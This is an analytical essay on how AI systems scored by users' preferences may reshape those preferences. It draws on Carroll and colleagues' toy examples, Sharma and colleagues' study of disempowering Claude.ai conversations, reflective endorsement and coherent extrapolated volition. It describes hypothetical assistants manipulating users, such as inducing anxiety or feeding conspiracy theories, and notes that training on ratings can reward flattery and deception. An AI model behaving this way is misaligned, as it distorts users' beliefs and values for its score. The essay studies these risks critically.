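Scoring an agent by the user's first preferences does not always keep the user as they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, his preferences change and he dislikes being one.

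An assistant scored by the ambitious Derek encourages him to take up poetry and then to stay with it. Once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10. If each step is a month and he becomes a poet in January, he scores the rest of the year at −110, while his earlier self counts those eleven months as a success. The assistant would behave the same way if the poet scored each month at −1,000, because it is scored only by the ambitious Derek. Carroll and colleagues conclude that this objective can have arbitrarily bad results for the person who has to live with them.

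Derek's first self accepted that poetry might make him unhappy, and a person can reasonably give up happiness for an achievement. If the poet were miserable but still glad to be writing, it would be hard to say that the assistant had wronged him. The example works because he no longer wants to be a poet at all, so continued encouragement serves an ambition that nobody has any more.

Everitt and colleagues argued that an agent scored by fixed preferences has no reason to change the person's actual ones. This is true of Derek's assistant in a narrow sense, because it gains nothing from his dislike of poetry, which is a side effect of getting him to write. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it makes the person develop differently from how they would have if the agent had done nothing.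 Derek's assistant meets that definition. The narrow definition helps predict whether an agent will look for ways to change people, but an agent that has no incentive in this sense can still change them as a side effect, as Derek's assistant did.

In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he scores each day at −1. The agent can persuade him to aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His earlier self scores this at 0, the best possible result, because he is drinking as much as he wanted to. Charlie now scores it at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is rather implausible, but it is easy to imagine a fitness app that gets people to their original goal by making them feel worse about themselves.

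### The same numbers with a different story

So far the numbers have seemed to show which self the agent should listen to. Carroll and colleagues test this by keeping Bob's numbers and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. The tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. The energetic Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it.

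Every quantity in Diana's case matches Bob's. Yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will be inclined to let the trainer nudge Diana, because they think the energetic Diana is the better judge of her own life. Carroll and colleagues are less certain about her than about Bob, since she may want some peace and have every right to it. But if nudging her is right and converting Bob is wrong, no formula that uses only these quantities can get both cases right, because an agent following it would have to treat Bob and Diana alike.

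One possible reply is that the model is incomplete, and that a fuller description would record that Bob's system changes him by feeding him conspiracy theories, while Diana's trainer gets her off the sofa. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on this incompleteness, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. Their argument leaves open whether legitimate and illegitimate changes differ. It shows only that a person's scores before and after a change are not enough to tell them apart, as one would expect if legitimacy depends on how the change came about.

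This is a problem for the earlier-self judge in particular, because it selects preferences only by when the user held them. Its scores reflect the tired Diana's preferences if the developer happens to ask her on the sofa, and the energetic Diana's if the developer asks after a run. The fact that a preference came first may be some evidence that it is free of the agent's influence, but not that it is free of anyone else's or that it is wise.

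### Acting only where every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing a self by giving all of them a veto. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could reach scores it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

EU_θ(π) is the total that self θ expects from policy π, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one where switching to another passing policy can't raise one self's expected total without lowering another's. Like the earlier-self judge, the agent never compares one self's points with another's.

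The veto prevents a failure that can occur when an agent scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. Suppose that in his ordinary state a man scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0. Interference puts him in an excitable state, in which he scores inaction at 25 and further interference at 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. An agent that maximizes the total will therefore interfere, even though the man prefers inaction by 5 points in both states.

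An agent that needs all of a person's possible selves to agree can still help in some cases. Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the agent may encourage either career. An assistant for Alice could renew her passport, since it is hard to imagine a version of her who would mind.

With Bob, however, the agent can do nothing. His natural self scores every conspiracy theory at −100 and would have scored inaction at +10, so he vetoes any policy that includes a conspiracy theory. The veto seems right for Bob, but the tired Diana vetoes the nudge in the same way, and the unhappy poet vetoes any encouragement to Derek. In four of the five examples for which Carroll and colleagues tabulate the best policies, the veto permits only the default action. They suggest that developers should perhaps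 ask whether to build the system at all when the veto permits nothing useful.

The selves with a veto also include some who may never exist, because a self counts as reachable if any policy could bring it about, however unlikely the agent is to follow that policy. If an agent could teach Bob to check sources but could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who hates source-checking, that hypothetical Bob can veto the lessons. A more persuasive agent could produce more such selves and so would face more vetoes, even if it had no intention of persuading anyone. This is sensible caution about powerful systems, but it protects the actual Bob's autonomy rather poorly, since he may want the lessons.

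Charlie is the exception among the five examples, and his case is worrying for the opposite reason. Carroll and colleagues list making him anxious as a best policy under the veto, though they mark it as hard to assess. The policy seems to pass because every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. An anxious Charlie is anxious in both halves of the comparison, so his anxiety cancels out. No self objects, even though Charlie's own daily score falls from −1 to −5. The veto takes into account how each self rates the results, but not whether Charlie minds being turned from one self into another.

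Carroll and colleagues recognise this limitation. They suggest that future models let people score the changes in themselves directly, which would help capture autonomy and the legitimacy of influence. Charlie could then object to being frightened, whatever he thought about the water. Taylor could object to an agent choosing a career for them. The present veto allows the agent to do this because every possible Taylor prefers either career to staying stuck.

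### How much the examples establish

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that failures exist. One example is enough to show that scoring an agent by the user's first preferences can lead to lock-in or harmful influence, but not to show how often either would occur. For either to occur, the agent would have to work from an old record of the user's preferences, plan far enough ahead for influencing the user to raise its score, and be able to influence them. The user would also have to be someone whose preferences would otherwise have changed.

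Good evidence supports the last condition. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that personality changes systematically over adulthood and that older people give more weight to emotionally valuable relationships. They also cite evidence that making a choice can itself change what people prefer, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An earlier-self judge is therefore likely to be out of date on the questions where the person's initial views were least settled.

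Their review also shows that a first preference can depend on when and how a person is asked. People often plan to wait for a larger reward, then choose a smaller one when it is close at hand. They favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates than as death rates, even though the figures are equivalent. Even a perfectly accurate model of January Alice can depend on whether she had eaten lunch and how the developer phrased the questions. If the developer makes her answers binding for years, they may carry more authority than she intended.

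The other conditions are less certain. As Carroll and colleagues interpret current practice, ordinary training on human ratings resembles scoring by the later self, so scoring by the earlier self is currently more a risk of certain designs than the way most chat models are trained. The risk is clearest in a personalised system that learns someone's preferences once and then trains for long-term results. Their examples give no estimate of how many people such a system would keep at their first preferences, and they call for studies with real human data.

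Later work has mostly moved away from fixed preferences. Kanwal and Tran propose judging how someone's values develop, including whether the person endorses that development on reflection and whether it is grounded in evidence. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of research on alignment among interacting people and systems, finds that recent studies share the intuition that AI systems should respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations. This only partly answers the freezing objection, because a system that follows every change will also follow those it has caused.

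The same worry arises for whole societies. An AI system trained on today's opinions may reinforce them in millions of users, whose opinions then train its successor. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests remedies with historical texts. It uses language models trained on writing from each century from the 13th to the 21st as stand-ins for the people of the time. In one test, an AI system learns from the stand-in for one century, and its output then influences the stand-in for the next, so old values can persist. The score depends on how closely the stand-ins' values keep up with actual history, with more weight on later centuries.

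Qiu and colleagues compared retraining the system on each century's values with projecting the trend forward and training on the projection. Retraining scored 36.7 with one training method and 38.6 with another. The best projection scored 39.0 with the first method, but with the second, the projections damaged the model too badly for it to finish the test. They call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. Their texts are almost entirely in English, and they found that the stand-ins reflected real changes in values only to a limited extent, which weakens any conclusion about lock-in among real people.

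The abolition of slavery, one of their examples of moral progress, shows why freezing a society's values would be so serious. Few people today would want a judge with the preferences of an 18th-century slaveholder. But the scoring method makes the opposite assumption from the earlier-self judge, because it rewards resemblance to whatever values came later. It would count a century in which values got worse as an improvement, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress.

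## Chat assistants and the approval of influenced users

Few people would let an 18th-century slaveholder judge the present, and similar reasoning favours letting Alice judge her year in December rather than January. By December she has more experience, and she has to live with the result. The override objection depends on deferring to the actual later person in this way. But her assistant has been talking to her all year and may have caused her to approve. Chat assistants are a good case for studying this problem because their makers already collect approval from people who have just used them.

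### When the last self scores everything

Carroll and colleagues use the term "final-reward objective" for scoring by the actual later person. It is the same sum as the earlier-self judge's, except that θ_H, the person's state after the last step, replaces θ₀ in every term. December Alice therefore scores January too. The argument for this objective is that people generally refine their wants over time, so their judgment in retrospect is the best one available. That is plausible in many ordinary cases. For example, someone who hated piano lessons at ten and is grateful for them at thirty is probably right to be grateful.

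The argument leaves out the agent's influence on the verdict. When Bob scored each step as it happened, converting him to conspiracy theories benefited the agent only from the third step. Under final reward, it benefits the agent from the first step, where converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. His initial distaste doesn't lower the agent's score, because he does the scoring only after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence.

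Alice's case is less dramatic. By December her assistant has soothed away her worries, and she is sincerely pleased. Looking back, she also approves of the reassurances it gave her in January, although she might have thought them irresponsible at the time. The assistant produced this approval by changing her standard instead of meeting it.

This problem also arises on a small scale when chat models are trained, because people rate a response after reading it and may already have been influenced by it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain flattery and deception in chat models, because training can reward a model for persuading the rater by any available means. But reading one answer is unlikely to change a rater's values, so the comparison with Alice supports a worry about short-term persuasion better than a worry about changes as lasting as hers.

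### What users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* is the main source of evidence about real users. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify and summarise the conversations.

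Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom shows a person's authentic values, the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. For value judgments, the rating is mild if a user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but still judges for themselves, and severe if they systematically hand over moral judgment to it.

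| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, or actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |
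| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. These rates are rough. The larger model's severity ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate case as mild counts as agreement. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise, and they expect other companies' assistants to differ.

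They then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. These conversations also became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not tell whether the rise was due to newer models, more open users or a change in who leaves ratings.

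Approval therefore does not filter out conversations that would worry a careful observer. It is harder to tell whether the assistant's influence produced the approval, because users choose whether to rate, their rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained reply. Most users had also asked for what they got. In the December sample, nearly everyone whose conversation raised the concern about value judgments had explicitly sought a verdict, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong, and few argued with the answer. Someone who wants a firm answer may simply be pleased to get one. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself.

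How much this approval affects a model depends on how the developer uses it. Developers commonly train a preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used a language model to help write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. For each, they sampled 32 responses from a chat model and used the preference model to pick the best from groups of increasing size. The preference model has more influence on the selected response when the group is larger.

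Selecting more strongly for replies the preference model scored highly did not noticeably change the rate of disempowering replies. So this preference model did not show the strong bias that raw ratings would suggest, but using it did not reduce disempowering replies either. The result is tentative because the prompts were unlike ordinary use and the grading was noisy. The grader sometimes classified two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

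### Who decides that harm occurred

To find harm that had actually happened, the researchers needed a sign of it in the transcript. For actions and value judgments, they relied largely on users' regret. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then came back and said that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. For beliefs, it was enough that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, even without regret, and most such users went on believing. Some had ended relationships or confronted people they took for conspirators.

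The study therefore identifies harm in two ways. It relies on the user's own later judgment when she disowns a message, but on the researchers' classifier when she thanks the assistant for opening her eyes to a plot against her. Setting aside her approval in the second case seems right, because whether the police are following her doesn't depend on her preferences, but it requires the classifier to be correct about the facts.

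In the feedback data, users gave above-average approval to conversations in which they adopted false beliefs, and much lower approval to those in which their actions or value judgments were distorted. The low approval is partly a result of how conversations were classified, since regret was often the reason for placing one in that category. The high approval is more informative because it shows that users can like a conversation that has misled them.

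Neither test would flag Alice's case if she were content and her assistant had never told her anything false. Sharma and colleagues found no cases of realised distortion of value judgments in the December sample. They caution that users may feel regret without returning to say so, or may take years to notice that they have changed. Finding no cases is therefore consistent with there being no affected users or a great many.

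Regret is also an imperfect sign of inauthenticity. Many of the users who disowned a message had seen it lead to rejection or a worse quarrel. They might have been delighted if the same words had led to a reconciliation, even though the words would have been no more their own. Some of what the study counts as acting against one's values may therefore be disappointment with the outcome.

A developer can usually learn more from a user's regret than from their approval. Training on ratings pushes an assistant towards whatever people approve of, so regret appears despite the training, whereas approval could come from good help or from effective soothing. If 80% of honestly advised users approve and 90% of soothed users do, then a user's approval is slight evidence that the assistant soothed them rather than advised them honestly.

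### Endorsement after the fact

A developer could ask for something more considered than a thumbs up. The cap on regret that Kanwal and Tran propose is one version, which they call reflective endorsement. They write τ (tau) for the whole course of events, including the changes in the person's preferences and beliefs, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. A policy is acceptable only if

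J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back, with the course of events. It is high when they would judge some readily available alternative better. The system can pursue other goals as long as this dissatisfaction stays within the tolerance ε_refl. J_refl denotes the quantity under this limit.

One advantage of the constraint over final reward is that it sets a limit rather than a goal, so an agent gains nothing by making a satisfied person ecstatic. It can also rule out a policy that the earlier-self judge would wrongly approve. Derek's assistant made him a poet because he had once wanted to be one, but he now wishes it hadn't, so the policy violates the constraint if the tolerance is low.

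Bob's case shows the circularity. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, but a simple way is to subtract the total Bob got from the best total he could have had by his final preferences. Over twelve steps, this gives the following.

| What the system does | Bob at the end | His score for what happened | Best score he could have had | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows him a conspiracy theory | Natural | 120 | 120 | 0 |
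| Shows him one at every step | Influenced | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Shows him one at each of the first eleven steps, then stops | Natural | −1,090 | 120 | 1,210 |

The constraint does not distinguish between the first two rows, because Bob is content in both, each system having led him to agree with it. The result in the last row is worse. If the system stops after eleven steps of conspiracy theories, Bob recovers and is appalled, but if it continues, he has no complaints. Any tolerance for regret below 1,210 therefore rules out letting him recover. Similarly, someone who leaves a cult may bitterly regret the years inside, so the easiest way to satisfy a rule that only limits regret is to keep people from leaving.

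Kanwal and Tran combine endorsement with limits on the amount of influence and a rule that the system should not be expected to worsen factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. The rule about errors would probably protect Bob, and it would stop an assistant from misleading Alice about her test results. But they deliberately confine it to facts and exclude moral disagreement, so it doesn't help with an Alice who knows the risks and no longer minds them. They also acknowledge that a person's verdict depends on when they are asked, and mention collecting endorsement over a period instead of at a single moment.

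Circularity alone doesn't discredit an endorsement. A graduate judges her education by standards that her education gave her, and hardly anyone concludes that her gratitude is worthless. But nobody adjusted her teachers by trial and error, over millions of pupils, towards whatever made pupils grateful. Training on approval does roughly that to an assistant, so the approval it later receives is weaker evidence that it has done well.

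At least one developer, Anthropic, uses the idea of reflective endorsement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. Under this document, whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. A programmer may be glad to have Claude write routine code, but a man who can no longer write to his sister without Claude may not endorse that reliance once he thinks about it.

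The word "would" means the model has to estimate what the man would say after reflection instead of waiting for his actual verdict. This moves the standard towards a better-informed version of him. It avoids training on a contented user's approval, but the model has to judge, mid-conversation, which of his habits he would disown. Anthropic cautions that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document. The conversations in the December sample took place the month before the document was published, so they can't show how well it works.

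### Waiting, telling and asking again

A developer who wants to keep the actual person as judge can try to make that person's endorsement harder to manufacture. The easiest way is to ask for it later. Some of the users who sent drafted messages regretted it almost immediately, so asking them a day later would have revealed regret that a rating on the draft missed. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train on long-term outcomes and that assistants check in with users from time to time.

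Delay helps Alice less if the assistant keeps reassuring her in the meantime. The developer could switch it off first, as with Bob, but time can also entrench a change. Kanwal and Tran cite research on the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course because they have already invested in it. After a year of fast food, Alice can conclude that the diet never mattered or that she has spent a year damaging her health, and she would find the first conclusion more comfortable.

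Disclosure is a stronger repair. The developer could tell Alice that training had rewarded the assistant for her satisfaction and that reassuring her was an effective way to raise it. It could also show her January's instructions next to the replies that gradually weakened them. If she then withdraws her approval, that approval depended on her not knowing how she had come to give it. The actual Alice still gives the verdict, which is a considerable advantage over a substitute judge. But someone has to write the disclosure, and its wording may also influence her. The assistant is a poor choice to write it, since it may have learned to phrase things in ways she finds soothing.

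Some users would still endorse an influence after learning about it, even though it misled them. Bob may learn that a recommendation system introduced him to conspiracy theories and be grateful to it, but his beliefs are still false. When an influence changes beliefs, the developer therefore has to check whether those beliefs are true as well as whether the user endorses the influence.

Alice's case is different if she has no factual errors left. Suppose she spends a month without the assistant, reads a fair account of what it did, and still thinks an enjoyable dinner is worth the risk. A month may be too short to undo the influence, but the same doubt applies to everything else that has shaped her, including the advertising and family habits behind her views in January. A developer who still prefers her January views needs a reason to give them authority over her dinner in December, and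 the assistant's influence alone no longer seems sufficient.

### Answers that change on their own

Another difficulty with asking again is that people change their answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them.

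The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were less consistent when a pair involved more trade-offs and when participants took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes reflect how people were thinking and are not just random noise. This is only partly convincing, because random noise would also cause more changes on difficult pairs. If two patients seem almost equally deserving, a slight lapse of attention can change the answer.

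They had more success separating patterns of change than explaining them. For each person and session, they fitted a simple model of how much weight the person gave each feature. Nearly half the participants belonged to groups that tended to simplify, relying more heavily on a few features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should prefer the earlier answers, or practice may have taught them what they cared about, which would make the later answers better. Another 153 people gave inconsistent answers and kept changing the weights. They might have been inattentive, still forming a view, or treating each case on its own merits. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right from the choices alone, and they conclude that a designer also needs people's reasons.

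Laypeople answered this hypothetical question over a period of days, so the percentages don't transfer directly to Alice's diet. They do show that a single answer from Alice in January and another in December could differ without any lasting change in her values. Answers could also change this way in a test of disclosure. Suppose 15% of users withdraw their approval after reading how the assistant influenced them. If 10% of similar users change their answer when simply asked again, disclosure accounts for only about five percentage points. A developer would therefore need a comparison group that answers twice without the disclosure. There is no such group for Alice alone, but the developer can ask her on several days and ask for her reasons, since she might give the same thumbs up because "I read that the old advice was wrong" or because "it kept telling me not to worry".

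Alice's rating should also be treated differently from her dinner order. The developer uses the rating as information to train a product, and she can hardly claim a right to have it raise the product's score. A developer who gives little weight to her thumbs up hasn't overruled her if the assistant still orders the burger when she asks for it. The override objection becomes stronger when discounting her ratings changes what the assistant will do for her. If training on other people's regrets produces an assistant that argues with her every evening, she has lost something she values, and telling her that her approval was unreliable does little to answer her objection.

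## Coherent extrapolated volition: scoring by a better-informed self

A developer whose assistant argues with Alice every evening could reply that she would agree with the assistant if she knew more and had time to think. Using this better-informed Alice as the idealised judge allows her views to change from what they were in January, because people change their minds as they learn and reflect. Defenders add that this doesn't overrule Alice, because the verdict is her own. The best-known version of the idea is a plan for a system far more powerful than a diet assistant.

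In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal to give an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers might write, because they could get it wrong and leave everyone else stuck with their mistakes. He proposed that the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed.

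### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky lists several ways a helpful person might respond, and they treat Fred's choice quite differently.

| What the helper does | Does Fred get the diamond? | What happens to his choice |
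|---|---|---|
| Lets him take box A | No | He gets what he asked for and may learn from it |
| Advises him to ask for box B | If he takes the advice | He chooses again |
| Opens both boxes for him to see | Almost certainly | He chooses again, knowing the facts |
| Hands him box B | Yes | The helper sets it aside |
| Secretly moves the diamond to box A | Yes | He gets the box he chose and never learns of his mistake |

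Opening the boxes, handing Fred box B and secretly moving the diamond all get the same score if only diamonds count, but only opening the boxes leaves the decision to him. Two people can therefore agree completely about Fred's volition and still disagree about what anyone may do to satisfy it.

A harder case than correcting a fact is one in which Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting other people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind finds that he is actually motivated by hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This extrapolation removes one of Fred's motives, but it is justified by Fred's own wish to hate nobody.

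Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when a person might end up wanting either of two things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance the person would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument before agreeing, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

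### What coherence requires

"Coherent" refers to agreement among different people's extrapolated wishes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought that blocking should be easier than acting, and that the AI should need wider agreement to steer towards one narrow outcome than to avoid one.

Distance from our present selves matters more for positive instructions than for warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely.

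These rules would suit a cautious assistant well, but before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to see them mainly as features of a pleasant society that people might choose. He feared that fixing them at the start would obstruct improvements. He wanted to start instead with an "initial dynamic", a procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer. The preferred procedure could then replace the initial one.

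That procedure is collective, so everyone else's extrapolated wishes could override an individual's. Yudkowsky accepted that it might coerce people and considered this a fundamental moral question. He started with a collective procedure because it could later let individuals decide for themselves, whereas a system built around individuals could not later become collective. For Alice's dinner, where nobody else has much at stake, a developer can extrapolate Alice's wishes alone. This version is the most favourable to the idealised judge, since nobody else's wishes can override hers.

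### Keeping people in charge

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. The extrapolation gives some weight to a person's immediate decision, but can override it if the person's future self would predictably be horrified by it. As people become wiser, their decisions should come to match their volitions, and their direct votes could then settle matters. He thought this transfer of power would happen gradually, without a special rule. He also wrote in a mailing-list message that running a correctly working system is supposed to be humanity's way of acting on its own wishes, not an independent AI's attempt to satisfy an external collective volition.

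The transfer depends on the system's assessment of when people are ready. The system is like a guardian who will hand over the money once his ward makes the decisions he expects a wise adult to make. He may be right each time, but she has to make the decisions he expects before she gains the right to disagree with him.

Yudkowsky considered a further check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before the AI acted irrevocably. He worried that this would let people from the past veto the future. Americans from 1800 who saw the year 2000, including many who wanted to abolish slavery, might be appalled by interracial marriage. He therefore allowed the programmers to switch the AI off but not to direct it.

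He was firmer about people's opinions than about their power. He wrote that if the extrapolated volition disagreed with him, he would have no obligation to change his mind, because it "has no moral authority", and that he would need to keep making his own decisions to grow up. He also guessed that the system would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, since they might stop working out their own philosophies. That worry is reasonable for a superintelligence, but in Alice's case it would mean an assistant that refuses to order the burger without explaining why.

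Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the proposal, restricts it to developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated targets. It also adds better self-control to the ways the imagined people differ from actual ones. That addition may decide the verdict for someone who wants to diet and keeps failing, but it matters much less for December Alice, who no longer wants to diet and so has no failure of will to correct.

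### One person's deliberation as the goal

Yudkowsky left the extrapolation procedure vague, and Christiano (2012) tried to specify one precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal through a procedure for finding out what is valuable, instead of a list of values. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes Christiano's proposal, the designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal, U, is whatever utility function (a rule for ranking outcomes) that person eventually produces.

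The AI would estimate U as best it could and act on the estimate, so nobody would have to run the centuries of thought. Christiano compared the definition to "let n be the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which picks out exactly one number although nobody could count up to it. He did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

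For a single user, Alice, the procedure copies her mind on some date and lets the copy think. If the developer copies her in January, before the assistant has influenced her, nothing the assistant does later can affect the copy's verdict. But the copy then has to anticipate everything the actual Alice will learn by living through the year. It could defer to her on some questions, though only if it thinks of doing so.

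If the developer copies her in December instead, the judge has her experience of the year but also the effects of being soothed throughout it. Long reflection might remove those effects, in which case the January and December copies would agree. If they don't, the assistant can raise its score by changing what Alice would conclude on reflection. Suppose the January copy would give the year 40 points and the December copy 90. A developer who scores by the December copy then rewards the assistant for making Alice's considered judgment easier to satisfy. Idealisation therefore removes the problem of influence only if reflection reliably undoes the influence, or if the developer fixes the starting point beforehand.

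Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged-reward objective, along with methods that correct for people's cognitive biases. This objective uses the same sum as the earlier-self judge, but replaces θ₀ with θ*, the one state whose evaluations the designer treats as correct. They see nothing wrong with this if θ* leads to good behaviour, but they think such a θ* is hard to choose in complex settings.

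They add that such an agent can still move the actual person away from θ*. If the idealised Derek valued a life of poetry, the assistant would encourage the actual Derek to pursue one, and he would end up hating it, as he did under the earlier-self judge.

### The reply in its steps

The defence of the idealised judge goes roughly as follows.

1. Alice's present wishes depend partly on errors, haste and impulses that she would rather not act on.
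2. Correcting these in ways she would accept reveals what she wants by her own standards.
3. The idealised judge makes only those corrections, so its verdict is the one she would reach herself.
4. Acting on the verdict that a person would reach herself does not override her.
5. So scoring the assistant by the idealised judge does not override Alice.

The argument works well when Alice has forgotten that a sauce contains peanuts, to which she is allergic. If the assistant leaves the sauce off her order, few people would say it has overruled her, because she would have left it off herself if she had remembered. The same defence applies to the salt in her burger only if that case is relevantly similar.

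The argument depends mainly on the claims that there is a verdict Alice would reach and that acting on this verdict respects her even while she disagrees with it. Philosophers have examined claims similar to both.

### Whether there is one informed Alice

Full-information accounts of well-being hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she had all the relevant information and understood it properly. Because these accounts concern only what is good for her, even a successful one would not establish who may decide for her. They also yield no single verdict on what is good for her if her informed wishes are indeterminate.

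David Velleman raised one version of this problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The form in which a person receives facts affects what she then wants. Alice might learn about heart disease from a table of risks, a film of an operation or an afternoon with a cheerful 90-year-old who has eaten burgers all his life. She could understand the facts correctly in each case and still want something different for dinner. Showing her every presentation does not help much, because someone has to decide how long she spends on each and in what order, and even ten items can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

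To compare two lives properly, the informed self seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether it can, because what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the others. Once Alice has experienced years of strict dieting and a heart attack, she cannot experience a carefree life of takeaways as someone who has never worried about her heart. She could forget each life before trying the next, but she would then need to remember them all accurately to compare them, and her reactions to those memories might depend on which came first.

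Both arguments leave room for idealisation to give an answer in some cases. It's hard to think of an order of presentation that would make Alice want an allergic reaction. Yudkowsky's treatment of spread allows for cases without an answer, since an AI that finds no convergence is supposed to leave the options open. A developer could follow the same rule. Suppose there are 100 reasonable ways of informing Alice, and she would leave off the peanut sauce under 99 of them but cut down on salt under only 55. The assistant could drop the sauce and let the actual Alice decide about the salt.

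That makes the idealised judge much safer but also much less useful for settling the question of diet. It would give a clear verdict mainly where Alice has made a mistake she would quickly recognise. The developer would also have chosen which ways of informing her count as reasonable, and a different choice might have produced 90 votes against the salt.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) connects this indeterminacy with a circularity. If Alice's idealised self determines what she should value, something must determine which idealisation is the right one. She could ask what her idealised self would choose, but she would have to pick an idealisation first to get an answer. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that people cannot define a quality by asking how they would define it if they had more of it. He proposed starting with simpler improvements, such as more knowledge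 and faster thought, and using the result to define wisdom. The procedure can then run, but the programmers still choose where it starts. He admitted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and was content with any that made a good place to live.

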